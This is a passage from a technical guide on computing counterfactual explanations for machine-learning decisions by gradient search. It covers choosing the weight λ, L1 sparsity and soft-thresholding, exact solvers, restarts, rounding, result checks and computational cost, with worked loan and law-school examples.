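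3. Try the midpoint. If it works, it becomes the new lower bound, and if not, the new upper bound.
4. Repeat, so as to close in on the largest λ that still gives an acceptable output.

Applied to the linear loan with a tolerance of 0.05, the search would go as follows.

| Alibi's λ | Extra income | Score still missing | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £9,500 | 0.125 | no |
| 0.01 | £11,750 | 0.013 | yes |
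| 0.055 | £10,625 | 0.069 | no |
| 0.0325 | £11,188 | 0.041 | yes |
| 0.0438 | £10,906 | 0.055 | no |
| 0.0381 | £11,047 | 0.048 | yes |

The first two rows show the sweep, and the other four show the bisection. The values converge on 0.04 (25 in the original formula) and £11,000. The bisection saves the applicant about £700 compared with the sweep alone.

Bisection tends to return a counterfactual that misses the target by almost the full tolerance, ε, because the closest acceptable counterfactual is normally the one that only just meets it. Alibi's defaults are a target probability of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, which in practice means a target of 0.95. If the loan applicant's score is a logit, she would need about £71,000 of extra income to reach 0.95. With a target of 0.6 and the same tolerance, she would need about £16,000 and end at 0.55. Seldon suggests a lower target for anyone who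 wants a looser definition of a counterfactual, but it seems closer to a necessity for a lender with a cut-off of 0.5.

Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances on MNIST* runs the search on an image of a handwritten 7, with a target probability of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01. When any other digit was allowed, the search returned a 9 with a probability of 0.992, just above the minimum of 0.99. When the digit had to be a 1, the probability was 0.9999, well inside the tolerance, which suggests that a smaller change might have been enough. Seldon notes that the first few values of λ typically give images unlike the training data, and that later values give sparser changes that are easier to interpret. Each image took six to nine seconds, and on images the repeated runs for λ become a large part of the computing time.

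Alibi allows up to 1,000 gradient steps for each λ and up to ten adjustments of λ. By default, according to Seldon's reference page for the code, *alibi.explainers.counterfactual*, a run ends early if 50 steps pass in which all the inputs found are solutions or none are. This saves time on easy cases but can end a run too soon when the model is confident in its original prediction. If each step moves an applicant's income by at most 0.1 MAD, 50 steps move it by at most 5 MADs, but the applicant at 0.001 needs a change of 17 MADs to reach even 0.5. Alibi would then change λ when the run only needed more steps. It also starts every search from the applicant's original data, so she cannot benefit from a random start that happens to be closer to a solution.

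The reference page describes the initial λ as a constant for the *prediction* part of the loss, which contradicts the objective on the method page. An engineer who relied on that description would raise λ when the search failed to reach the target, and this would make the result worse.

### One λ for everyone, or one for each person

Many researchers avoid the repeated runs by fixing λ for a whole dataset. *GradCFA*, for example, tried 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on its test set and used 0.5 for every term in its objective, partly to match earlier work. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) varied the weights on validity and distance separately, using census, criminal-justice and home-credit data. A larger weight on distance gave smaller changes and usually changed fewer decisions, while a larger weight on validity had the opposite effect.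 Testing several weights this way can find a good compromise for the average person, but the applicants above had thresholds ranging from 2 to 1,250.

Veglianti and colleagues put the weight on the distance, as Alibi does, and compared fixed values of 0.1 and 0.5 with the largest value that still changed the prediction for each item. These are the results for four of their ten datasets.

| Dataset | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.5 | Success with a separate weight per item | Time, compared with 0.1 |
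|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 92% | 79% | 98% | 15 times |
| ModelNet40 | 93% | 83% | 100% | 14 times |
| NTU2012 | 97% | 93% | 97% | 18 times |
| House | 54% | none | 24% | 5 times |

Across ten datasets, choosing the weight per item beat a fixed weight of 0.1 on six, tied on three and lost on one, but took 5 to 26 times as long. The fixed weight of 0.1 did nearly as well on most of the datasets. A fixed weight of 0.5 did much worse on several and found no counterfactuals on House.

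Unexpectedly, the average edit was larger with the largest workable penalty than with the fixed weight of 0.1 on every dataset, although the largest penalty should give the smallest edits. Some of the difference could come from successes on difficult items that the fixed weight missed, but the edits were larger even where the success rates tied. The drop on House is also odd, because a search that tries many weights should do no worse than one of them. Veglianti and colleagues point out that a prediction can change during the search and change back when they round partly deleted links to kept or deleted. A search for the largest possible penalty ends with predictions that have only just changed, which rounding can most easily undo. An engineer who has to round categories or whole numbers afterwards should probably use a weight somewhat below the largest one that works.

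### Stopping rules, the learning rate and what tuning can fix

The search can also stop as soon as the decision changes, without waiting for the optimiser to converge. The Python library rocelib does this in its version of the method. It uses cross-entropy, which avoids the flat region, and fixes the weight on the distance at 0.1. It stops once the probability is 0.001 past 0.5 or after half a minute. If the search fails, rocelib prints a message but still returns the failed input, so the user has to check the result.

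Stopping at the first crossing changes the role of λ, because the search returns the point where it crossed the boundary instead of the minimum of the objective. Adam starts by moving every feature by about the same amount per step. If income and savings rise together, the loan applicant crosses after about one MAD of each, or £8,000 more income and £2,000 more savings. The change with the smallest L1 distance would have been £12,000 more income and the same savings. The L1 penalty would return savings to their original level only after further steps.

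The effective weight on the prediction loss in the code also depends on the number of features. The code adds the prediction loss to each feature's change and then sums the results, so it counts the loss once per feature. With ten features, the effective weight is ten times the set value of 0.1. The same setting can therefore produce a different balance between reaching the target and staying close when the number of features changes from one dataset to another.

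Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, tested how much these settings matter. They trained small neural networks on four datasets (wine quality, diabetes, concrete strength and power plant output), each with 4 to 11 features scaled from 0 to 1. Their main subject was missing data, so they deleted one, two or three values from each input and filled them in with estimates. For the Wachter method, they then varied λ, the learning rate and a stopping margin, which is how far past the boundary the search has to go before it stops. They tried each combination on 100 test inputs per dataset. In their version, λ runs from 0, where only the prediction counts, to 1, where only the distance counts.

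On the concrete data, validity stayed consistently high even at λ = 0.98. If the two terms have weights of λ and 1 − λ, the distance counts 49 times as much as the prediction loss at that value. This ratio is less extreme than it sounds because, in features scaled from 0 to 1, one unit of distance is a feature's entire range. The effect per unit, m, can therefore be far larger than the effect per MAD, and the threshold for λ is correspondingly lower. A λ that works well with one scaling may therefore work poorly with another.

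Changes to λ below 0.8 made no further difference on either the concrete or the power-plant data. A wider stopping margin tended to increase validity, as did a higher learning rate. Leofante and colleagues suggest that larger steps carry the search further over the boundary before it stops. λ also started to matter when the stopping margin was 0.5 or more. If the margin is in units of probability, a search with a boundary of 0.5 would then have to reach a probability of at least 1 to stop, so the stopping rule never applies and λ determines where the search ends.

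Tuning λ did not solve the problem on the power-plant data, which has only four features. Validity reached just 80% even at λ = 0, with no distance penalty. Leofante and colleagues attribute this to local minima in the gradient search. Their main experiment with two missing values supports this explanation. The method reached the desired class for every input in the concrete data but for only 65% to 93% of the power-plant inputs, depending on how they filled in the missing values.

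The 80% is the share of recommended changes that still work when applied to the true input, before any values were deleted, not the share of counterfactuals that the model accepts. An exact solver in the same study always found a counterfactual, but with two values missing, its changes worked on the true power-plant inputs at most about half the time. Some of the failures at λ = 0 must come from bad estimates of the missing values, which no setting of λ can correct. The wider margins and larger steps probably helped by leaving room for those errors. On complete data, they might only make the changes larger.

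### Signs of a badly set λ

A result identical or nearly identical to the original input usually means that λ is below the threshold. Small differences can remain because most software treats the slope of the L1 distance as zero at the starting point. The first step therefore moves features without any penalty, and the penalty then pulls them back, leaving tiny changes, about the size of one step, spread over many features. If the original prediction is extremely confident, changing the loss is likely to work better than raising λ.

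If a change goes in the right direction but stops short of the target, the remedy is also a larger λ, or a target slightly further past the cut-off. With a linear score, everyone for whom the same feature has the largest effect should fall short by the same amount. If doubling λ does not roughly halve the shortfall, the search has run out of steps or hit the limit of a feature's range.

When λ is too large, the output is on target but the change is bigger than necessary, often altering several features where one would do. The objective's value may also jump up and down from step to step instead of falling. Russell points out that with a linear model, the objective has no separate local minima at any λ. Runs from different starting points should therefore reach the same value, and if they don't, the optimiser has not converged. With a neural network, the values could also differ because the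 runs reached different local minima.

Plotting the prediction loss and the distance separately during a run reveals most of these problems. Alibi can record both, and Seldon recommends checking that neither dominates and testing the default settings on one's own data. It helps to include some of the most confident refusals in that test, because a λ that works for applicants near the cut-off can leave the others' feature values unchanged.

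## Running the search and checking what it returns

Once the engineer has chosen a distance, a loss and a starting λ, the whole search goes as follows.

1. Scale the features. Write each one as a change from the applicant's own value, in MADs, so that her original data becomes a list of zeros.
2. Initialise. Start the first run at her own data and later runs at random values within each feature's range.
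3. Take a step. Compute the gradient of the weighted prediction loss and move the input against it, allowing for the L1 penalty.
4. Clip. Move any value that has left its feature's range back to the nearest limit.
5. Test the output. If the model gives the desired decision and the input is nearer than the best valid one so far, save it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the objective stops falling. If the run has found nothing valid, raise λ and carry on from the last input.
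7. Restart from a new random input, as many times as the budget allows.
8. Return the nearest valid input from all the runs, or report a failure if there is none.

Step 5 differs slightly from the original method, which keeps the end point with the lowest objective. A finite λ can leave that end point just short of the target, so it is safer to save valid inputs during the search. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) does this by checking all the steps of a run and returning the nearest one at which the predicted class had changed.

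Clipping should happen inside the search loop so that the other features can adjust to compensate. The unscaled law-school search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Clipping it to 4 after the search would have removed more than three quarters of that increase without changing the exam score to compensate.

### Does the optimiser matter?

Wachter and colleagues called the choice of optimiser "relatively unimportant" but reported no comparison. Their claim is plausible for getting the model's output to the target, but much less so for leaving features exactly unchanged. Small unwanted changes in grades and exam scores would not show in their tables, which give both to one decimal place.

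The L1 penalty makes the search difficult because it has a kink at each feature's original value. Its slope is +1 per MAD above that value, −1 per MAD below it, and undefined at the value itself. *A Gradient-thresholding Algorithm for Sparse Regularization* (2020) points out that simple gradient descent therefore doesn't work on an L1 term, and that one has to use a *subgradient*, which at the kink can be any slope between the two.

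In the loan example, plain gradient steps move savings back and forth across their original value, even though the best answer leaves them unchanged. With λ = 25, that answer raises income by £11,000 and ends 0.05 short of the target. At that point, raising savings would reduce the loss at a rate of 2 × 25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5 per MAD but increase the penalty at a rate of 1 per MAD. Suppose savings are £240 (0.12 MADs) too high and the learning rate is 0.1. While savings are above the original value, each step lowers them by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 MADs, or £100. Once they are below it, raising them reduces both the loss and the penalty, so the next step raises them by 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15 MADs, or £300.

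The table shows savings over five steps, with income held at its final value and the slope of the loss treated as constant. The Adam column uses Adam's usual settings.

| Step | Plain subgradient | Adam | Soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +£240 | +£240 | +£240 |
| 1 | +£140 | +£40 | +£140 |
| 2 | +£40 | −£160 | +£40 |
| 3 | −£60 | −£110 | £0 |
| 4 | +£240 | −£2 | £0 |
| 5 | +£140 | +£135 | £0 |

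The plain steps cycle endlessly through the same four values. A learning rate of 0.001 would shrink the jumps to £1 and £3, but savings would land on zero only by chance, and the next step would move them off it again.

Adam also takes steps about as long for a weak feature as for a strong one, because it divides a running average of each feature's slope by a running measure of that slope's size. For example, a third feature might add only 0.001 to the score per MAD. At the applicant's own data, the loss has a slope of 12 for income and 0.03 for this feature, so a plain gradient step would move income 400 times as far. Adam's first step moves both by 0.1 MADs, along with every other feature whose slope isn't zero. The penalty then pushes the changes to weak features back towards zero, where they oscillate. This is easy to overlook in a model with three features, but with fifty the explanation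 could list fifty changes.

Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, found the same symptom with Alibi's basic gradient search, which, according to its documentation, "loosely follows" the 2017 paper. They explained a neural network's predictions for 20 home-credit applications with 23 features each. Alibi's search changed all 23 features every time, while the random sampling in DiCE changed about 1.5 on average. They counted any difference as a change, so hopping alone could explain why all 23 changed. But it can't explain why Alibi's counterfactuals were also more than twice as far from the originals, at 0.54 scaled units per feature against 0.23. A search that minimises L1 distance should not produce more distant counterfactuals than random sampling does. Either the search had not converged or its target probability was higher than DiCE's.

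The paper's credit-card example, which uses a random forest and four features, shows more clearly how unnecessary changes can remain in the result. The applicant was 21, had a debt score of 3.5 and had been in her job for five years. In the printed run, Alibi returned an age of 20.87, a debt score of 4.023 and 5.016 years of employment, so she would also have to be seven weeks younger and have worked six days longer. The paper's constraint-based search changed only the debt score, to 4.022, which changed the forest's prediction to approval. This search took 1.9 seconds on average, against 52 for Alibi.

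So the optimiser matters a good deal for sparsity, unless the engineer cleans up afterwards.

### Soft-thresholding

There is a simple repair, which statisticians have long used for problems with an L1 penalty. It leaves the penalty out of the gradient and applies it as a separate operation after each step. If z is a feature's change, in MADs, after a gradient step on the loss alone, and η is the learning rate, the new change is

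sign(z) · max(0, |z| − η)

This is *soft-thresholding*. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that it gives sparse answers because it sets values smaller than the threshold to exactly zero and shrinks larger ones by the threshold. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats the two operations.

In the table, soft-thresholding matches the plain steps until savings are £40 too high. The next gradient step raises the excess to £140, which is below the threshold of 0.1 MADs (£200), so soft-thresholding sets it to zero. After that, each gradient step adds £100 and soft-thresholding removes it.

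When the search starts from the applicant's own data on the full two-feature problem, the first ISTA step raises income by £8,800 and savings by £1,000. The following steps raise income further and reduce savings, which return to exactly their original value after 14 steps. Within a few more steps, the income increase settles at £11,000.

FISTA, the fast version, adds momentum by taking each gradient step from a point beyond the latest one, in the direction of the last move. In *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012), the extra distance is a fraction of the last move, and that fraction starts at zero and grows towards one. The paper describes the form of these updates as unintuitive, but they provably converge faster on convex problems.

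Several counterfactual methods work this way. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) uses FISTA and clips the result to the allowed range after the shrinkage. Clipping preserves the zeros because the original value is always inside the range. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) extends the approach to tabular data. The prototype method above also uses FISTA, and Alibi's documentation recommends that method for getting better counterfactuals in less time. *S-CFE* applies the same kind of accelerated step to penalties that favour sparsity more than L1 does, and reports sparser counterfactuals as a result.

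Even with soft-thresholding, the constant step size that *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) gives for guaranteed convergence shrinks in inverse proportion to λ, as it does for plain gradient descent.

### Russell's objection and the exact alternative

The narrow valley that forms along the decision boundary at large λ was one of the reasons Russell gave in 2019 for abandoning the weighted objective altogether. He compared it to the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisers:

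(1 − u)² + 100(v − u²)²

The second term is close to zero only along the curve v = u², so the function has a narrow, curved valley with its lowest point at u = v = 1. An optimiser reaches the valley quickly but then moves along it slowly, because almost any straight step climbs one of its sides.

The comparison suits neural networks better than the linear models Russell used, because a linear score has a flat decision boundary and therefore a straight valley. The valley is still steep-sided, and its best point still lies at a kink, which is the other half of Russell's complaint. In the savings example, the slope is +0.5 just above the original value and −1.5 just below it, so an optimiser that stops only when the slope approaches zero will never stop.

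Russell's answer was to go back to the constrained problem and hand it to a solver. For a linear score this is a *linear programme*, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear. An absolute value is not linear, but one can split each feature's change into a rise and a fall, neither of them negative, and add the two. For the loan applicant the programme reads:

minimise r₁ + f₁ + r₂ + f₂

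subject to 0.4(r₁ − f₁) + 0.2(r₂ − f₂) ≥ 0.6, with every variable at least 0

Here r₁ and f₁ are the rise and fall in income, and r₂ and f₂ those in savings. The solution is r₁ = 1.5 with everything else at zero: £12,000 more income and no change in savings. There is no λ to tune and no shortfall. (Anyone coding from the paper should know that its expanded programme applies the score's coefficients to the sum of each rise and fall, which loses the direction of the change. They belong on the new values.)

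Categorical features turn this into a *mixed-integer programme*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that owning a home instead of renting adds 0.9 to the applicant's score and 1.8 to the distance. A solver that may use fractions sets ownership to two-thirds, at a distance of 1.2. Rounding up to full ownership gives a valid counterfactual at a distance of 1.8, but raising her income instead would have given one at only 1.5. A solver that has to choose 0 or 1 for ownership finds the counterfactual that raises her income.

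In Russell's credit data, a column can hold either a quantity or a code. The usual encoding gives each code its own yes-or-no column, which increased the number of columns from 23 to 56. A gradient search can switch on several codes for the same original column at once, producing an impossible record. Russell added constraints that require each original column to hold either a quantity or exactly one code, and that let the quantity vary only when no code applies. He called the region these constraints allow the "mixed polytope". Every answer inside it translates back into a possible credit record, provided the yes-or-no columns are held to 0 or 1.

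For linear models, this seems clearly better than the gradient search, but it depends on linearity, and most models people want explained are not linear.

### Local minima and restarts

Russell's point that linear models have no separate local minima holds only when f is the raw score. When f is a probability, it is nearly flat around a confident refusal, and the search can get stuck there, as it did for the applicant at 0.001. With a neural network, even the raw score can go up and down.

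Suppose a network's score improves as an applicant's income rises by up to £8,000, where it is still 0.1 below the cut-off. The score then dips, recovers, and reaches the cut-off at an increase of £24,000. A search that starts from her own data stops near £8,000. Raising λ doesn't help, because the slope of the prediction loss is zero at the peak and multiplying it by a larger λ leaves it at zero. A search that starts from an increase above £24,000 comes back down to £24,000 and succeeds.

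Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list the known failures of gradient searches. These searches can get stuck in poor local minima, change the input far more than necessary, miss a counterfactual that exists, and return very different results for nearly identical inputs.

Restarts help with these problems, but their guarantees are limited. Adding a run can never make the best result worse. Any valid result proves that a counterfactual exists at that distance or nearer, but ten failures don't prove that none exists. If a share p of the random starts leads to the nearest counterfactual, n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, though p is unknown for a given model and applicant. When p is a fifth, three starts find it about half the time, and 14 find it with 95% probability. When p is one in a hundred,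 reaching 95% takes 299 starts.

The choice of starting points also matters. The version that Ignatiev and colleagues tested, from the Python library mlxtend, starts from the data of a real person whom the model already assigns to the target class, rather than from random values. This starting point is a valid input, but it differs from the applicant's data in nearly every feature, and the search has to bring each unneeded difference back to exactly zero. Starting from the applicant's own data avoids that work, but the search may get stuck close to where it began. A sensible mixture is to start one run from her own data and the rest from elsewhere.

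### Models with no useful gradient

The output of a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, changes only in jumps, so a numerical estimate of its slope depends on the size of the change in input. If the applicant earns £30,000 and the nearest threshold is at £40,000, raising the income by £100 gives an estimate of zero. Raising it by £12,000 gives a nonzero estimate, but one that averages the jump over the £12,000 and doesn't show where it happens.

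In tests by Geada and colleagues, Alibi's search changed all 23 features on the neural network but only about 11 on boosted trees, where it also came closer to the original inputs than any other method they tried. The trees' thresholds may explain the difference. When nudging a feature crosses no threshold, the estimated slope is exactly zero and the search leaves that feature unchanged.

*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) ran what it calls a Wachter-style search on a random forest, with numerical gradients for the 20 most important features and three restarts. The search changed nearly all features, which the paper describes as known behaviour for gradient methods on such models. But the search used squared L2 distance, which favours spreading changes across features, so the result is little evidence about the L1 method.

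Other approaches don't use gradients. DiCE offers methods that sample inputs near the original and work with any model. For tree ensembles, Vidal and Ferry describe a mixed-integer programme that represents the counterfactual's path through every tree at once and is guaranteed to find the smallest change. Another approach uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, and narrows that distance by bisection.

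### Rounding

Gradient-based search changes numbers gradually, so categorical features must first be encoded as numbers, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (2021) notes. The search usually returns fractions for these features, and rounding them changes the input after the search has balanced the prediction loss against the distance penalty.

In the law-school results, when race could take any value, the MAD-scaled L1 search gave student 1 an exam score of 35.0 and a race of 0.1. With race held at 0, the same student needed a score of 34.0 to bring the prediction down to the average. Rounding 0.1 to 0 and keeping the 35.0 would therefore have left the prediction above that target. For student 4, rounding would have erred in the other direction. The search gave an exam score of 39.3 with a race of 0.2, but 35.8 was enough with race at 0, so rounding only the race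 would have left the exam score 3.5 points higher than necessary.

When a feature has several categories, rounding can cancel the change entirely. Suppose the search moves a tenant from "renting" to a blend of 0.4 renting, 0.35 owning and 0.25 living with family. Renting is still the largest value, so rounding returns her to "renting" and removes whatever the other 0.6 had added to her score.

The most reliable way to get valid values for a categorical feature is to run the search separately for each possible value, as Wachter and colleagues did for race. Rounding the categories, holding them fixed and continuing the search over the numerical features takes less computation. For whole-number features such as missed payments, rounding away from the original value is usually safer than rounding to the nearest integer, because the change is then at least as large as the one the search found.

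### Checks on the result

These checks need only the model's predictions, so an outside auditor can run most of them too.

1. *Query the model again with the final input.* It should be the rounded input, exactly as the applicant will read it, and it should pass through the same preparation as a real application. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for every method they compared, and also rejected any input with values outside the observed ranges.

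2. *Count the changed features above a stated threshold.* *GradCFA* counts a feature as changed only if it moves by at least an amount that the user sets. The amount matters: in the credit-card example, the count is three with no threshold, two with a threshold of 0.1 and one with a threshold of 0.2. A good threshold is the smallest difference that would mean something to the applicant, such as a year of age or £100 of income. Changes below it should go back to zero in the input itself, and the engineer should then query the model once more. Twenty leftovers of 0.04 MADs, each in a feature with an effect of 0.1, add 0.08 to the score between them, which can be the difference between approval and refusal.

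3. *Revert the changed features one at a time.* Put one feature back to its original value and query the model. If the decision is still the desired one, leave it there. Go through the list again until nothing more can go back, since reverting one feature can make another unnecessary. This costs one query per changed feature on each pass, and it would almost certainly have removed the seven weeks and the six days. It doesn't always find the shortest explanation. If the search raised the loan applicant's income and savings by one MAD each, she would be refused without either change, yet 1.5 MADs of income alone would do. Ignatiev and colleagues use a stronger test, in which a solver checks whether any new values for the remaining features would still change the decision. In their experiments about two changes were enough on average, where the Wachter-style search had made about 20.

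4. *Compare the restarts.* The engineer should record each run's distance, the features it changed and whether it was valid. If the nearest result came up in most of the runs, more restarts are unlikely to improve on it much, although all the starts may have missed the same small region. If it came up only once in twenty, a nearer one may well remain, and more runs are worth the time. When runs change the same features by slightly different amounts, they probably stopped too early, and a smaller learning rate with more steps should bring them together. When they change different features at similar distances, each is a separate explanation, and the applicant may find the second-nearest easier to act on.

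## How the cost grows with the number of features

The work needed for one explanation is the product of four numbers:

cost = R × K × T × G

R is the number of runs from different starting points, K is the number of values of λ in each run, T is the number of steps at each value, and G is the computation needed for one gradient. Explaining many decisions multiplies the total by the number of decisions. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) reports running times that rise roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

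Alibi's default limits, listed in Seldon's *CF*, set K × T to 10 × 1,000, so a search from one start computes at most 10,000 gradients. Ten restarts would raise the limit to 100,000. The number of features, d, mainly affects G, and the size of that effect depends on whether the engineer can differentiate the model.

### One backward pass for all the slopes

A model computes a prediction through a long sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. *Reverse-mode differentiation*, which neural-network training also uses, runs through the sequence once and stores every intermediate result. It then works backwards from the output, handling each operation once and calculating how much the output would change with each intermediate result. When it reaches the inputs, it has the slopes for all d features.

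*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, uses the product of many numbers as an example. Multiplying 100 numbers takes 99 multiplications. The slope for each number is the product of the other 99, so computing the slopes separately takes 100 × 98 = 9,800 multiplications. A backward pass needs at most two multiplications for each original one, so computing the product and all 100 slopes takes about 300.

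For any model built from simple operations, computing the whole gradient likewise takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one prediction, and that multiple does not depend on d. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often about 4 to 5. The multiple depends partly on which operations one counts. The backward pass also needs memory for the intermediate results, which is negligible for a small network on tabular data but can be a constraint for a large image model.

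Extra features still increase the computation needed for each prediction, though often less than proportionally. A network with two hidden layers of 20 units has 521 parameters if it takes 3 features and 6,461 if it takes 300. A hundred times as many features therefore means about 12 times as much computation, because only the first layer grows. The distance penalty has one term per feature, so the work to compute it grows in proportion to the number of features, d, as *GradCFA* notes, but each term takes only a few operations.

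The number of steps, T, can also rise with d. For smooth convex functions, Gasnikov and colleagues give a bound on the error of gradient descent after k steps:

error ≤ 2L‖x₀ − x\*‖² / (k + 4)

Here L measures how sharply the function curves, x₀ is the starting point and x\* is the minimum. Both L and the distance from x₀ to x\* can depend on d, although d does not appear in the bound. With a linear score, the curvature of the weighted loss is proportional to ‖w‖², the sum of the squared effects, which is 0.2 for the two-feature loan. Adding 100 features with an effect of 0.1 each would raise the sum to 1.2, and the search could need up to six times as many steps.

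If a random start puts each feature about one MAD from its best value, the squared starting distance is about d, the number of features. A run that starts from the applicant's own data only has to cover the change itself, which in the loan example is 1.5 MADs of income, regardless of the number of other features.

### Nudging one feature at a time

Without gradient access, the engineer can estimate the slope for feature k from two predictions, one with the feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower:

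slope for feature k ≈ (f(x′ + εₖ) − f(x′ − εₖ)) / 2ε

Here εₖ changes only feature k, by ε. This *central difference* takes 2d predictions per step. The table gives the totals for Alibi's limit of 10,000 steps, with times that assume one millisecond per prediction.

| Input | Features | Predictions per step | Predictions for 10,000 steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 30 columns | 30 | 60 | 600,000 | 10 minutes |
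| Grey 28×28 image of a digit | 784 | 1,568 | 15.7 million | 4.4 hours |
| Colour 224×224 image | 150,528 | 301,056 | 3.0 billion | 35 days |

With gradient access, and a gradient that costs as much as two to three predictions, the same 10,000 steps would take 20 to 30 seconds in every row. (In reality a prediction for the large image would take longer than one for the table, with either method.)

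With the law students' three features, central differences take six predictions per step, which is not much more compute than a backward pass. With 30 features, they take 20 to 30 times as much compute as a backward pass. A lender running its own model can tolerate that, but it could be expensive for an outside auditor. At a tenth of a penny per prediction, one explanation with 30 features could cost £600, and one for the digit £15,680.

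One-sided differences, which compare each nudged input with the unchanged one, need only d + 1 predictions per step but are less accurate. Features that the search holds fixed need no nudging, so if an applicant can change only 5 of her 30 features, a step with two-sided differences takes 10 predictions instead of 60. Encoding categories adds features. It expanded Russell's credit data from 23 columns to 56, which would raise the count from 46 predictions to 112.

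The size of the nudge also affects the estimated slope. Alibi's default is 0.01, and users can set a different value for each feature. Suppose a scoring service rounds probabilities to two decimal places. For the loan applicant at a probability of 0.4, moving income by 0.01 MADs in each direction changes the probability by about 0.002 in total. The two rounded probabilities will usually be identical, so the estimated slope will be zero. A larger nudge would avoid this but, as with tree ensembles, would make the estimate less precise.

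### Batches and random directions

The 2d predictions for one step do not depend on one another, so the engineer can submit them as a single batch. A graphics processor might evaluate 1,568 small images in little more time than it takes for one. Batching does not reduce the number of predictions, so an auditor who pays for each one still pays the same amount. The steps have to run in order, because each starts where the last one ended.

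Another approach moves all the features at once. The engineer picks a random direction e of length 1, queries the model a small distance μ either way along it, and uses the estimate

g = d × (f(x′ + μe) − f(x′ − μe)) / 2μ × e

Estimating the gradient from one random direction takes two predictions, however many features there are. The average of these estimates over many directions is almost exactly the true gradient, but any single estimate is very noisy. For a linear score with d features, a single estimate is typically √d times as long as the gradient, or 28 times for the 784-pixel digit. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient takes about d directions, or 2d predictions, which is as many as nudging each feature in turn.

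In general, these methods need more steps, which cancels the saving on each step. Gasnikov and colleagues report that methods of this kind need about d times as many calls as a gradient method, where d is the number of features. For smooth convex functions, a matching lower bound shows that no method restricted to function values can avoid that factor over a wide range of accuracies.

For convex functions, the factor can fall to about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the minimum lies within a known L1 distance of the start and the method is designed for that case. A counterfactual that changes only one feature gets the full reduction, because its L1 and straight-line distances are equal. The reduction disappears if all d features change equally, since the L1 distance is then √d times the straight-line distance. The loss of a neural network usually isn't convex in its inputs, so the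 theorem usually doesn't apply to it.

Some applications need fewer function evaluations than these bounds predict. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes language models with around a billion parameters using only function values. They hypothesize that the number of evaluations depends on how many directions matter to the function rather than on the total number of directions.

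With a linear score, the prediction loss varies in only one direction. A small random-direction step never lowers the score, and on average raises it by as much as an exact gradient step at the same learning rate. But the random step is typically √d times as long and changes every feature. The search could therefore reach the target with few predictions and still need many more to undo the unnecessary changes. Those changes may not matter to someone who only wants to fool a classifier, but they matter a good deal in an explanation that should list one or two changes.

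### A laptop experiment from 2019

Van Looveren and Klaise measured the cost of searching with and without gradients in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*. They used a ThinkPad T480 laptop with an Intel Core i7-8550U processor, so the times are largely outdated, but the number of predictions per step does not depend on the hardware.

Their baseline closely resembles the 2017 method. It replaces the squared error with a hinge loss, the amount by which the probability of the original class exceeds that of the most probable other class. It measures distance with an elastic net (0.1 times the L1 distance plus the squared L2 distance) and optimises with FISTA.

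The experiments used two datasets. The first has 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 breast tumours. A network with two layers of 40 units was trained on the first 550 tumours, and counterfactuals were generated for the other 19, using five random seeds for each. The second is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The classifier was a small convolutional network, and counterfactuals were generated for 50 digits from each of the ten classes with three seeds, making 1,500 for each version of the objective.

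With gradient access, the baseline took an average of 2,752 steps and 2.68 seconds for a tumour, and 5,158 steps and 13.06 seconds for a digit. The digits have 26 times as many features, but the search took only about five times as long, with nearly twice as many steps and each step taking 2.6 times as long. The data and the network also differ, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of the number of features, d, but they are consistent with d having only an indirect effect when gradients are available.

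On the digits, Van Looveren and Klaise report that the baseline spends most of its time finding a workable weight for the prediction loss. Their appendix lists this weight as a constant 1, which may be its starting value. One likely reason the weight is hard to find is that the hinge loss uses probabilities, so it is nearly flat when the classifier is confident.

They then hid the digit classifier's internals and estimated its gradients with central differences. On one digit from each class, 100 steps took 54.64 seconds on average, so each step took about 216 times as long as with gradient access. The slowdown includes both the 1,568 predictions per step and the overhead of making them.

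The paper does not report a complete search with numerical gradients. If such a search needed the same 5,158 steps, at 0.5464 seconds each, it would take 2,818 seconds, or about 47 minutes, to produce one explanation. Errors in the estimated gradients might lengthen the search, and a better starting weight could shorten it considerably.

### Class prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise's remedy was to steer the search towards typical examples of another class. For the digits, they trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The compressing half is the *encoder*. The method works as follows:

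1. Ask the classifier to label a representative sample of the data.
2. Encode the sample and the image to be explained.
3. For each class, average the encodings of the K examples nearest to that image (K was 5 in the main experiment). This average is the *class prototype*.
4. Choose the nearest prototype from a class other than the original one.
5. Add a penalty to the objective for the squared distance between the encoding of the changed image and that prototype.

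The experiment on the tumour data did not use an encoder. Its prototype was a nearby real example from the other class, found with a *k-d tree*, an index that speeds up searches for near neighbours.

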